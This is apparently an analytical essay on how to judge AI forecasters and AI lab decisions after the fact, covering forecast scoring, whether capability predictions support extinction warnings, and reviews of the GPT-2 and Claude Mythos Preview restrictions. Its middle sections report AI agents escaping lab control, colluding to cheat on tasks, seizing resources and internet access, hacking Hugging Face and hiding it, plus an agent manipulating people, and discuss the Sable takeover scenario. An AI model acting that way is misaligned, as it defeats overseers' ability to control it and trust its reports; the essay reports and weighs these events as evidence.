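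Schmidt's other forecasts count too. In April 2025 he predicted that AI would replace most programmers within a year, according to SAN's *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year*, but it didn't. If, to use invented numbers, he had put 50% on the maths forecast and 80% on the programmer forecast, while a sceptic had put 10% and 5%, the maths result would favour Schmidt by 50 to 10, or five to one. The programmer result would favour the sceptic by 95 to 20, or 4.75 to one, because those are the chances they would have given to most programmers keeping their jobs. If the two forecasts are independent, the results almost cancel out.

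Schmidt may also have been repeating what other people in the industry told him. He began his April forecast with "We believe, as an industry", and he has written of a "San Francisco consensus" about how soon AI will transform work. *More thoughts on benchmarks*, a post on the mathematics blog Silicon Reckoner, quotes him on this with some scepticism. If his forecast came from lab leaders such as Demis Hassabis, whose public remark had influenced Mayland, its success is mainly evidence that the lab leaders knew something. That would be a reason to listen to Schmidt when he passes on their views, but not to trust him as much on subjects where he has no such sources.

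Marcus probably deserves to lose more credit than people who merely thought the forecast unlikely. Calling it "pure fantasy" suggests he put the probability near zero. If Schmidt had said 50% and Marcus 1%, the result would favour Schmidt over Marcus by 50 to one, but over an expert who had said 10% by only five to one. Marcus could fairly reply that he was rejecting Schmidt's date or some larger claim, so the exact wording matters for him too.

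Marcus's reasons have had mixed success. He argued in *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame* that Nobel-calibre science requires "sound logic, reliable causal reasoning, and originality", and that AI had no firm grasp of any of them. He was writing about science, but an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem is hard to reconcile with a lack of sound logic. He also noted that human scientists still chose the research goals, and this has held up better. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) makes the same point about this November's results.

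AI company leaders have probably gained more credit from 2026 than Schmidt has. Todd thinks they were only slightly too optimistic, and that someone who expected their six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done well. The record looks worse in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, which had settled five forecasts by 4 September and marked four as misses. The misses included predictions by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would write 90% of code, and by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

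The two verdicts differ partly because the website counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd counts it as nearly right. The website also chooses the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than average, and its count ended four days before the Navier–Stokes announcement. Five forecasts are too few to settle the matter.

### Two forecasters who marked their own work

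Todd and Cotra both checked their earlier forecasts and published the results. For three of Todd's five formal LEAP forecasts, the outcome fell within the range he had given. His other two, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were much too low.

Todd gives two explanations. He hadn't known whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also thought about benchmark gains in percentage points, although low scores tend to multiply. If a score has just doubled from 2% to 4%, the same amount of progress would raise a score of 10% to 20%, but he had been expecting closer to 12%. The second explanation is especially useful because other forecasters can apply it to new benchmarks. Todd says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025, which is better evidence than the explanations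 themselves.

He also reviewed a less formal article from March 2025 and linked to an archived copy so readers could check it. But the copy dates from February 2026, so readers can't use it to rule out earlier edits.

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 are a cleaner test because she gave each one a probability. In January she listed five tasks she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones she gave about a 20% chance. She scored them in an August post on Planned Obsolescence (2026).

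| Area | 80% task | Status on 13 August | 20% task | Status on 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Nearly | Make a short film of festival quality | Not done |
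| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make an excellent story game, such as a ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Maths | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal could publish | Done "in spirit" |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with maths furthest ahead. But someone who gives five tasks a 20% chance each should expect one to happen, and if the maths paper counts, AI had done one of the five by August. A result can therefore surprise a forecaster without being a sign that her probabilities were bad, although AI still had four and a half months to complete the other four tasks.

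It is uncertain whether the paper counts. The January text requires AI to "write a paper that could get published" in a top journal or conference. Several people told Cotra that AI couldn't yet explain its research well enough to do that, but she decided that the forecast had been beaten anyway, because she had been "mostly thinking about the math itself" when she made it. She may be remembering correctly, and she probably wasn't trying to look good, since she had bet against the event. But a forecaster who wanted to claim a success could make the same argument, and nobody could check what they had been thinking.

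The wording of another task changed between the two posts. In January, AI had to do as well as "a top player" at *Slay the Spire 2*. In August, the standard was a top player with 50 hours of practice, which is easier to match. AI fell well short of both standards, so the change did not affect the result.

A written number doesn't preserve the reasoning behind it. About a year after predicting $17 billion for the AI Digest revenue question, Cotra had to reconstruct how she had reached that figure. At first she thought she had misread the question as asking for the whole year's revenue. Then she realised that she must have multiplied the starting figure by the growth she expected, which would give the right kind of number whichever way she had read the question.

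These two are probably more accurate than most people who comment on AI. Those with embarrassing records have less reason to publish them.

### Comparing what people say now with what they wrote

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (September 2026) complained about people who respond to each new AI result with "no one ever denied that" after denying it themselves. He is probably describing something real, but he names nobody. He also paraphrases what sceptical computer scientists said twenty years ago, so readers have to rely on his memory. When a person's earlier and later statements are both available, the differences between them tend to be subtler.

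*Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) compares two of Musk's forecasts. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". In August 2026 he wrote that AI would do anything digital "at a superhuman level by the end of next year". Marcus accuses him of quietly moving the date from 2025 to 2027. That is mostly fair, since the new forecast doesn't mention that the old one failed. But Musk called the first forecast a guess, and the second covers only digital tasks, so they aren't quite the same. Marcus doubted both and offered each time to bet a million dollars, so his record is much clearer than that of most critics.

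Marcus has also shifted his argument. The day after OpenAI released its maths papers, he wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026) that the system might be a real step towards general intelligence, or only "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data in a verifiable domain". This doubt about how widely the methods will apply is reasonable, and it doesn't contradict his earlier claim that AI lacked logic and originality. But it is a narrower objection, and he didn't mention in his comments that day that he had dismissed a forecast of such results. Someone who read only the October comments could easily think he had always expected AI to do well at maths.

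Optimists can also misdescribe the past by making everyone else sound more doubtful than they were. In May 2026 Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told *Nature* that a year earlier "people thought maybe there would be some fundamental obstruction" that kept language models from going beyond their training data (Castelvecchi, 2026). Some people did think so, but in mid-2025 the median LEAP expert gave AI a 60% chance of helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, which is hard to reconcile with a widespread belief in a permanent barrier. Most of the experts seem to have had more doubt about when AI would be able to do this than about whether it ever would.

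Even an organisation that collects forecasts can misreport them. The Forecasting Research Institute first announced that LEAP's experts gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the experts had predicted what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to the world in 2030. Someone who expects 23% of panellists to choose that scenario might be almost certain it won't happen. Readers noticed the error within weeks because the institute had published the original question, and the institute corrected the report.

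Some forecasters admit that they were surprised, including the team behind the scenario *AI 2027*, who were already among the most bullish. Their November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), calls the degree to which AI is now speeding up AI research "very unexpected" and prints the old forecast beside the new one. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers before 2029. All of them now think that this will probably happen in 2027.

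## Does being right about AI capabilities make someone right about AI risk?

A correct forecast about AI capabilities should raise trust in the forecaster's view of AI risk only if both came from the same understanding of how AI works and people who expect less danger thought the predicted result less likely. Recent surprises often don't meet the second condition, because many people who expected fast progress also expect to keep AI under control.

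People often make forecasts and warnings about AI together, so the two are easy to confuse. In November, the *AI 2027* team forecast that AI will probably be able to replace a company's researchers in 2027 and warned that we would then be "in a very bad position", as Wennerberg (2026) notes in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* In response, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a "maybe 20%" chance that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers didn't intend, will stop people from living normally within a year. Aaronson, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, summarizes Yudkowsky's decades of warnings as the claim that AI might soon exceed human abilities and then kill everyone. Each new AI result makes the first part of that claim look better, and readers may give Yudkowsky credit for the second part too.

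### The steps from a forecast to a policy

Suppose a researcher, Anna, wrote in 2023 that AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2026, that AI this capable would probably escape human control, and that governments should therefore ban further development. After the Navier–Stokes solution, an admirer decides that she was right all along and backs the ban. This reasoning depends on four beliefs, each of which needs its own evidence.

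- Anna understood AI progress. Her full list of dated forecasts, with her reasons, would help to show this.
- The same understanding led her to expect danger. If she forecast progress by extending trends in computing power, but took her fear from a philosophical argument about goals, the success of the trends says little about the argument.
- The danger is real. The best evidence would be events to which worried and unworried people gave different probabilities beforehand.
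- A ban would reduce the danger at an acceptable price. This depends on whether countries would comply, whether inspectors could catch cheats, and what the world would lose by waiting.

An admirer who is 80% sure of each belief, given the ones before it, should be only about 41% sure of all four. The ban might still be a good idea for reasons that don't depend on Anna's forecast.

People who take powerful AI seriously disagree widely about the danger. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) reports that Elon Musk puts the chance of doom at around 20%, Dario Amodei puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, and the safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives 99.99%. These estimates are too far apart for fast progress to show that all three are right. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave 10% to 20%, but added that anyone who offers such a number is "making a wild guess". His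 own guesses have varied. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025) quotes him giving a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years, and also saying in 2024 that he thought the risk was above 50%.

Working inside a lab doesn't guarantee that someone is right about AI risk either. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Later that month, staff at OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind called such warnings vague, according to *Inside the labs, the doom consensus cracks* (Linford, 2026).

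### Do accurate forecasters agree about the danger?

If good forecasters mostly shared one view of AI risk, that would be a reason to take the view seriously. The largest test so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants (80 superforecasters and 89 experts) made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

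Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
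| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each result favours the experts by between two and four to one. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to one, but that would count one surprise four times, because language models improved faster than expected at all four tasks for much the same reasons. The right combined ratio is probably much closer to the ratio for a single result.

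Experts forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters did, but they were less accurate on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts had expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. So we can't tell from the AI results alone whether AI experts understood their subject unusually well, or whether experts of all kinds tend to expect a lot from their own field.

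Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did not beat two simple methods, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, so combining forecasts helped much more than choosing between superforecasters and experts.

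The institute then compared each person's accuracy with their beliefs about risks up to 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was significant. The institute concluded that short-run accuracy so far is only limited evidence about whose views on long-run risk to trust.

This result does rule out a very strong relationship. With 169 people, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so a correlation of 0.5 would have been clear. A modest one could have been missed, because 38 questions measure a person's skill poorly. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.25 between skill and belief would show up as about 0.13.

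The overall score also combines questions on different subjects. Someone who expected every technology to advance quickly would have gained points on AI and lost them on hydrogen, which could hide a link between accuracy about AI and worry about AI. Using only the AI questions would avoid this, but because AI progress was fast, everyone who expected fast progress would score well, whatever their reasons. If those people also worry more, the analysis would find a correlation between accuracy and worry even if the worry were mistaken.

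Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on such risks is slow and that short-run proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one as forecasters of AI progress, but it wouldn't show whether general AI is dangerous.

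### How much credit should carry over?

How much a correct prediction supports a view depends on how likely the result was under rival views. In an invented example, an observer divides belief among four views of AI, two of fast progress and two of slow progress. A surprising result then occurs that had a 60% chance under both fast-progress views and a 10% chance under both slow-progress views.

| View | Belief before | Belief after |
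|---|---|---|
| Progress is fast and AI is dangerous | 20% | 40% |
| Progress is fast and AI is manageable | 20% | 40% |
| Progress is slow and AI is dangerous | 15% | 5% |
| Progress is slow and AI is manageable | 45% | 15% |

The observer's belief in fast progress rises from 40% to 80%, but their belief in danger rises only from 35% to 45%. Even that small rise occurs because they already thought danger more likely if progress was fast. The result doesn't favor either of the two fast-progress views, which remain equally likely.

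Suppose instead that nobody had held the view that progress is fast and AI is manageable, and that its 20% had belonged to the fast and dangerous view. The same result would then raise belief in danger from 55% to 85%. In this case, the correct forecast about capabilities does support the warning about risk, because both came from the same model of the world and the result was unlikely under the main rival view. In real debates, many people hold the fast and manageable view, so the first calculation is usually the better guide.

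Progress in AI capabilities can also change an estimate of danger without anyone deserving credit. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a LEAP survey from May and June 2026 in which experts estimated the chance, by 2100, of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who accepts those numbers, and whose belief in rapid progress rises from 20% to 80%, should raise their estimate from 3.6% to 8.4%, which is a big increase but still far below Yampolskiy's estimate.

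People who expect slow progress are not always relaxed about AI, either. In the same survey, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median expert gave 62%.

People can also be too quick to discount someone's risk estimates because that person's technology predictions failed. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses some of Yudkowsky's failed technology predictions to question how far readers should trust his estimates of the danger from AI. The author calls the record "pretty mixed" but admits to deliberately choosing poor predictions and says a full survey would look better. Selecting failures skews the record, just as selecting successes does. In reflections added to the post later, the author says they would either drop the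 overall claim about deferring to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a year later

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, published under the book's name, restates the book's central claim that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds artificial superintelligence (AI that is much better than humans at everything) with anything like current techniques and understanding.

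*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), published on the book's first anniversary, lists what had happened since the book came out. Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to hack at the level of a nation state, and an agent at Anthropic manipulated people. AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. Groups of OpenAI's agents worked together to cheat on tasks and to get resources and internet access. OpenAI disclosed the problem only at the end of July, and in August outsiders learned that it was much worse than the first announcements implied.

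MIRI's *The Problem*, whose authors include Yudkowsky and Soares, makes a similar case in five claims: AI won't stop at human ability, superintelligence will pursue goals, those goals will very likely be wrong, this would be lethal, and sufficiently aggressive policy can prevent it. The table sorts these claims and the main replies to them by whether events have tested them.

| | The case for extinction | Replies |
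|---|---|---|
| Tested | AI can do intellectual work that the best humans had failed to do. Agents can break out of a lab's control and hide it. | People will find the first AIs that are slightly smarter than humans easy to control. The events of 2026 count against this, though not decisively. |
| Fits rival views too | AI systems pursue goals, and some of those goals are wrong. | Superintelligence is possible, but physical work will slow it down. |
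| Untested | A superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone. An international ban would prevent this. | A superintelligence couldn't or wouldn't kill everyone. Smaller disasters will lead to protective rules in time. |

The mathematical proofs AI produced this year support the claim that AI won't stop at human ability. They are strong evidence against the view that AI would stall, but some of the book's critics never held that view. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026) writes that he always assumed AI could become better than the best humans. The proofs give readers no reason to prefer Soares's view to Kaveh's.

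The escapes are better evidence for the book. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and in many cases tried to conceal what they had done, according to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026). In the book, a fictional AI called Sable escapes its lab and runs copies of itself on machines nobody is watching. Soares found the July incident encouraging because the public saw some of what he had been warning about and nobody is known to have suffered lasting harm.

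The real agents matched the start of the Sable story much better than its end. Sable also has several abilities that the most powerful models lacked when AI in Context wrote *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, its notes for a video version of the story. According to the notes, one of these abilities is reasoning in raw numbers instead of ordinary language.

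The cause of the agents' behavior is also unclear. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives AI goals its makers never intended. But an engineer could say that the agents took forbidden shortcuts because training had rewarded them for finishing tasks, and that better training will stop them. Both explanations predict cheating and attempts to get more resources. They differ on what will happen when developers train newer and more capable models not to do this, so the next few generations of models should provide stronger evidence than the July incident did.

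A list of alarming incidents should also be read alongside the searches that found nothing. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts and reported no evidence of coordination between its agents, according to Linford's *An AI extinction alarm meets 481 million transcripts* (2026). This might mean that the trouble came from how OpenAI ran its agents, which would make it easier to fix, or that Anthropic's agents had fewer chances to work together.

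The final step, from a superintelligence with the wrong goals to the death of everyone, remains untested. Soares says he is confident in the way that someone playing chess against the champion Magnus Carlsen is confident of losing, without knowing which piece will deliver checkmate. Kaveh, a physicist, rejects this comparison. He argues that moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and that nobody could prepare a coordinated global attack unnoticed. A proof about prime numbers gives little support to either side, and evidence about how much AI speeds up factories, robotics and biology would be more useful.

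A past mistake gives some reason to be careful with objections like Kaveh's. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger recalls critics dismissing arguments about AI because they required someone to "magically" get billions of dollars' worth of computing power, which companies later did by ordinary means. But the blogger doesn't name these critics, and an objection about physical limits could still be right even though this one about money was wrong.

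*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes the broader complaint that no evidence could refute the book's case. This is largely true of the central claim, because nobody can test it before superintelligence exists, and if it is true, nobody will survive to record the result. But events in the summer of 2026, after the paper was written, showed that some of the earlier steps in the argument can be tested.

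Dated forecasts of disaster can also fail. Soares thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than a decade left. If people are still here in ten years, a critic who put the risk near zero will have given that outcome more than twice the probability Soares did. Shorter periods provide less evidence. If a normal year follows Shlegeris's 20% warning, someone who had said 1% will have given that outcome a 99% chance, compared with his 80%.

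In *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025), a sceptic proposed that people seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 feels basically like 2025. Valentine admitted not knowing how to define this precisely. A larger problem is that AI progress alone could make 2028 feel very different, and people worried about doom would then pass the test without any new evidence that AI is dangerous.

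### Knowing how capable AI will be, but not how it becomes dangerous

Someone can forecast capabilities well and still miss what makes them dangerous. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, a forum post written after the release of ChatGPT, gives the example of internet access. In early debates about AI risk, people spent a lot of effort on whether a superhuman AI could get online from a sealed computer. The author knew of nobody who had pointed out that companies might connect increasingly capable AI to the internet because it was profitable. By the time safety tests showed that a model was dangerous, wide release would already be normal and hard to reverse.

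The post compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic. The author had expected lockdowns to cause larger differences between countries, and had overlooked that people would stay at home anyway once they heard about crowded hospitals. An otherwise good forecast of infections could still be wrong because it left out how people would react. The author expects some important feature of AI's rise to look just as obvious afterwards, and wonders whether this sense of obviousness is hindsight bias.

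A commenter who had written a 2018 book chapter replied that the internet example had not been missed. The chapter included a diagram that showed escape as only one of an AI's routes to freedom, and as irrelevant if somebody released it. A 2015 paper had also discussed the financial incentives to deploy ever more capable systems. Another reader joked that the commenter had hidden the idea in chapter 22, having bought the book and read a good part of it without seeing the chapter.

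The development was foreseeable in the sense that at least one person had foreseen it in writing, but that doesn't mean an ordinary reader at the time should have known which of many warnings to pick out. The writer also remembered making the same point in old online comments but couldn't find them, so that memory doesn't deserve the credit that the published diagram does.

Another commenter on the post expected, with more than 50% confidence, that the first AIs slightly smarter than humans would be "relatively safe and highly controllable", because people could unplug them. This prediction is partly about how AI will become dangerous, so the July incident is more direct evidence about it than any benchmark score. The agents hacked another company and hid it, so it is hard to call them highly controllable. But no lasting harm is known, and the prediction may not apply yet if those agents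 were not smarter than humans overall.

Today's forecasters may be wrong about how people will react. In the LEAP survey on major risks, some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity, and others did not. Someone who is good at predicting AI test scores has no obvious advantage in predicting what governments will do.

### From danger to policy

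Soares wants governments to treat a rogue superintelligence as at least as serious a threat as nuclear weapons. He said on a podcast that he could imagine supporting air strikes on Canadian data centres if the centres had a real chance of producing one. Other people who warn about AI offer no plan. The headline of *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) includes the complaint that Coxon never explained what anyone should do about it.

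People who agree that the danger is serious can still disagree about the remedy. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that nobody can be more than 90% sure that everything that has to go right in a race to superintelligence will go right, so racing has at least a 10% chance of ruining the world. The philosopher Will MacAskill replied that he expects people to make a mess of the future even if they solve alignment. He wants to try many approaches at once, and thinks the book's supporters come closer to relying on just one. No capability result could settle this disagreement, because it is about which policies would work.

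Fast progress may weaken the case for a particular policy. If superintelligence is 20 years away, governments have time to negotiate a treaty and set up inspections. If it is two years away, the danger is more urgent, but the treaty is less likely to be ready in time. A forecaster who correctly predicted short timelines and the danger they bring could therefore still be wrong to recommend a treaty.

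The July incident provides more direct evidence about a narrower policy, requiring AI companies to report accidents. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a forum post from September 2026, accuses OpenAI of disclosing problems only when outsiders forced it to. The author already distrusted self-regulation and became much more confident in that view after the incident. That change is reasonable if the author would have become less confident had OpenAI disclosed the incident promptly and fully. A company's silence about an accident is good evidence for mandatory reporting, whether or not superintelligence would kill everyone.

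## How should an AI lab's decision be judged once its consequences are known?

A fair review of a lab's decision starts with what the lab knew and could have done when it decided. Reviewers can then use the consequences to check particular estimates. Judging a decision is harder than scoring a forecast, which can be compared with what happened, because a lab carries out only one option and nobody sees the results of the others.

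### Why a good precaution often looks needless

Suppose a lab can restrict a new model to a few partners or release it to everyone. Restricting it guarantees a loss of 1 unit in sales and benefits to users. Releasing it causes no loss unless criminals use it for a serious attack, which has a 5% chance of happening and would cause a loss of 40 units. The expected loss from release is 0.05 × 40 = 2 units, so restriction is the better choice.

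Yet release would have done no harm in 95% of cases, so critics who say that nothing would have happened are probably right. That doesn't mean the lab should have released the model. Over 100 such decisions, a lab that always restricts loses 100 units, while one that always releases loses about 200. The second lab still gets the better result 95 times out of 100, and it has a 60% chance of making ten releases in a row without an accident.

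Observers also learn very little from a harmless release. Suppose an observer thinks the chance of an attack is equally likely to be 5% or 1%. At 1%, the expected loss is only 0.4 units and release is the right choice. One harmless release raises the observer's confidence in the 1% figure from 50% to 51%. It would take 27 harmless releases in a row to raise it to 75%, and few labs have released that many comparable models.

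If the lab restricts the model, observers don't get even that much evidence. If the partners use the restricted months to repair their software, the precaution may also remove the evidence that it was needed. A rival's release of a similar model gives some idea of what would have happened if the lab had released its own, but people tend to give too much weight to the outcomes of options not taken, as Baron and Hershey's students did with rejected gambles.

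The lab also has private information, and its staff may not remember their own thinking accurately. *Tackling the Monday-Morning Quarterback* (Louie, Rajan and Sibley, 2007) reviews experiments in which observers mostly showed hindsight bias after both good and bad results, while decision makers showed it only after good ones. A lab whose release goes well may therefore say it always knew the model was safe. Strong opinions seem to have a similar effect. In a field study the paper describes, people showed hindsight bias about someone else's decision only when the result agreed with what they already thought. Interviews with either side after the event are a poor guide to what the lab knew.

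### A review in five steps

A reviewer can limit these problems by working in a fixed order.

1. Fix the date of the decision. Anything that became known later goes into a separate file until the last step.
2. List what the lab knew on that date and what it could cheaply have found out, using documents from the time where they exist.
3. List the options, including dull ones such as waiting two weeks or releasing a weaker version.
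4. Write down a range for the probability and cost of each important result, then reach a verdict.
5. Open the second file. For each thing that happened, name the estimate it bears on and say how far that estimate should move.

For the fourth step, the reviewer often needs only a break-even point. In the example above, restricting causes a loss of 1 unit and an attack causes a loss of 40, so restriction is right whenever the chance of an attack is above 1/40, or 2.5%. Reviewers who put the chance at 4% and 15% would both favor restriction, despite their different views of the risk. If serious estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point, ranging from 1% to 10%, a sensible lab could have chosen either option.

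The last step can still overturn a verdict, for example if leaked files show that the lab saw an alarming test result and hid it. Commitments the lab made in advance also help, because they leave the reviewer less to reconstruct. A reviewer who knows the outcome may still think about it, but a written list lets other people see where it may have influenced the verdict.

### GPT-2, with seven years of consequences

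OpenAI's decision about GPT-2 is old enough for most of its consequences to be visible. GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI published a paper about it and released a version less than a tenth of its size, but held back the full model. In its announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, OpenAI warned that people might use the model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, or automate spam, phishing and abuse. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

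The best argument for withholding GPT-2 was that OpenAI could still release it later, but could not undo a release. A delay would keep researchers from using one model for some months. But OpenAI had shown only that GPT-2 could write fluent text, not that spammers and propagandists lacked fluent text. Competent engineers could also learn from the paper roughly how to build their own copy. Anima Anandkumar, then head of machine learning research at the chip maker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping the model, spreading fear and making the work harder to reproduce.

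OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019 and the full model in November. By then, two recent graduates of Brown University had built and published a model of the same size, using about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Opinions of OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model have changed with events, although the facts OpenAI had when it made the decision have not. In February 2019, critics mostly called it a publicity stunt. Once the full model was out and nothing much had happened, it looked like a false alarm, and sceptics still bring it up when a lab describes a model as too dangerous to release. After 2022, when chatbots made fluent machine-written text common and easy to produce, it became possible to argue more flatteringly that OpenAI had seen the problem coming three years early.

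The lack of apparent harm after GPT-2's full release in November 2019 is fairly good evidence that a full release in February would also have done little harm, because ordinary readers had gained hardly any protection against fake text in between. This counts against OpenAI's estimate of the danger, but much less against its decision to delay, which gave up little and was easy to reverse. Releasing the model in stages also let OpenAI test its fears, since misuse of the medium-sized versions would have been a reason to keep the largest one back. The later flood of machine-written text deserves little weight either way, because it came from much stronger models.

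### Restricting Claude Mythos Preview

Dario Amodei co-wrote the GPT-2 paper. Seven years later, Anthropic, the company he led, faced a similar choice with much more evidence of danger. On 7 April 2026, it announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the reasons the company published that day. In a few weeks, the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of video software that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting it. The model could often write code to exploit the flaws as well. Anthropic kept the details of many flaws secret because they had not yet been repaired.

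Anthropic gave the model to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use. The alternatives included releasing the model to everyone at once, keeping it inside the company, or delaying its release until better safeguards were ready.

The strongest argument for restriction was again that Anthropic could reverse it. The company could widen access at any time, but it couldn't undo attacks that criminals had already carried out. It also said it didn't yet have safeguards good enough to block the model's most dangerous outputs, and planned to try new ones on a less dangerous model first. Restriction gave defenders a head start on fixing flaws that would have existed even if Anthropic had released nothing.

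There was also a respectable case against restricting the model. Anthropic expected other developers to reach similar abilities before long, so restriction could gain only limited time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published the same day to report the model's test results, concludes that catastrophic risks remained low and notes that the company's safety policy didn't require the restriction. The first organisations to benefit were mostly very large, and the announcement was excellent publicity for a product that outsiders couldn't test. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who suspected the claims were "overhyped" and complained that the role of humans in finding the flaws was unclear.

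The low rating for catastrophic risk is weaker evidence against the decision than it seems, because the policy uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence. A wave of bank and hospital hacks could do serious damage without reaching that level.

Anthropic published no probability of serious misuse, which makes the fourth step difficult. It estimated the global cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year, while warning that this is hard to estimate. That is about $83 billion over the two months before it released a model of the same class. If the restriction cost Anthropic and its would-be customers $1 billion (an invented figure), it was worthwhile as long as an open release would have raised the cost of cybercrime by more than about 1.2% on average over those months. A rise of that size seems quite possible for a model that could break into every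 major operating system. Restriction therefore looks like the better choice, given the information available on 7 April.

At least one outsider reached that view without knowing what would follow. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on the day, in the title of his post, that the restriction "sounds necessary to me" (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*). Such dated opinions are useful to a reviewer, though Willison, like everyone else outside Anthropic, relied heavily on what the company had chosen to publish.

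### What the later evidence adds

The most thorough later check is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026), which separates finding a flaw from exploiting it. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about 15 tests and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of that trend.

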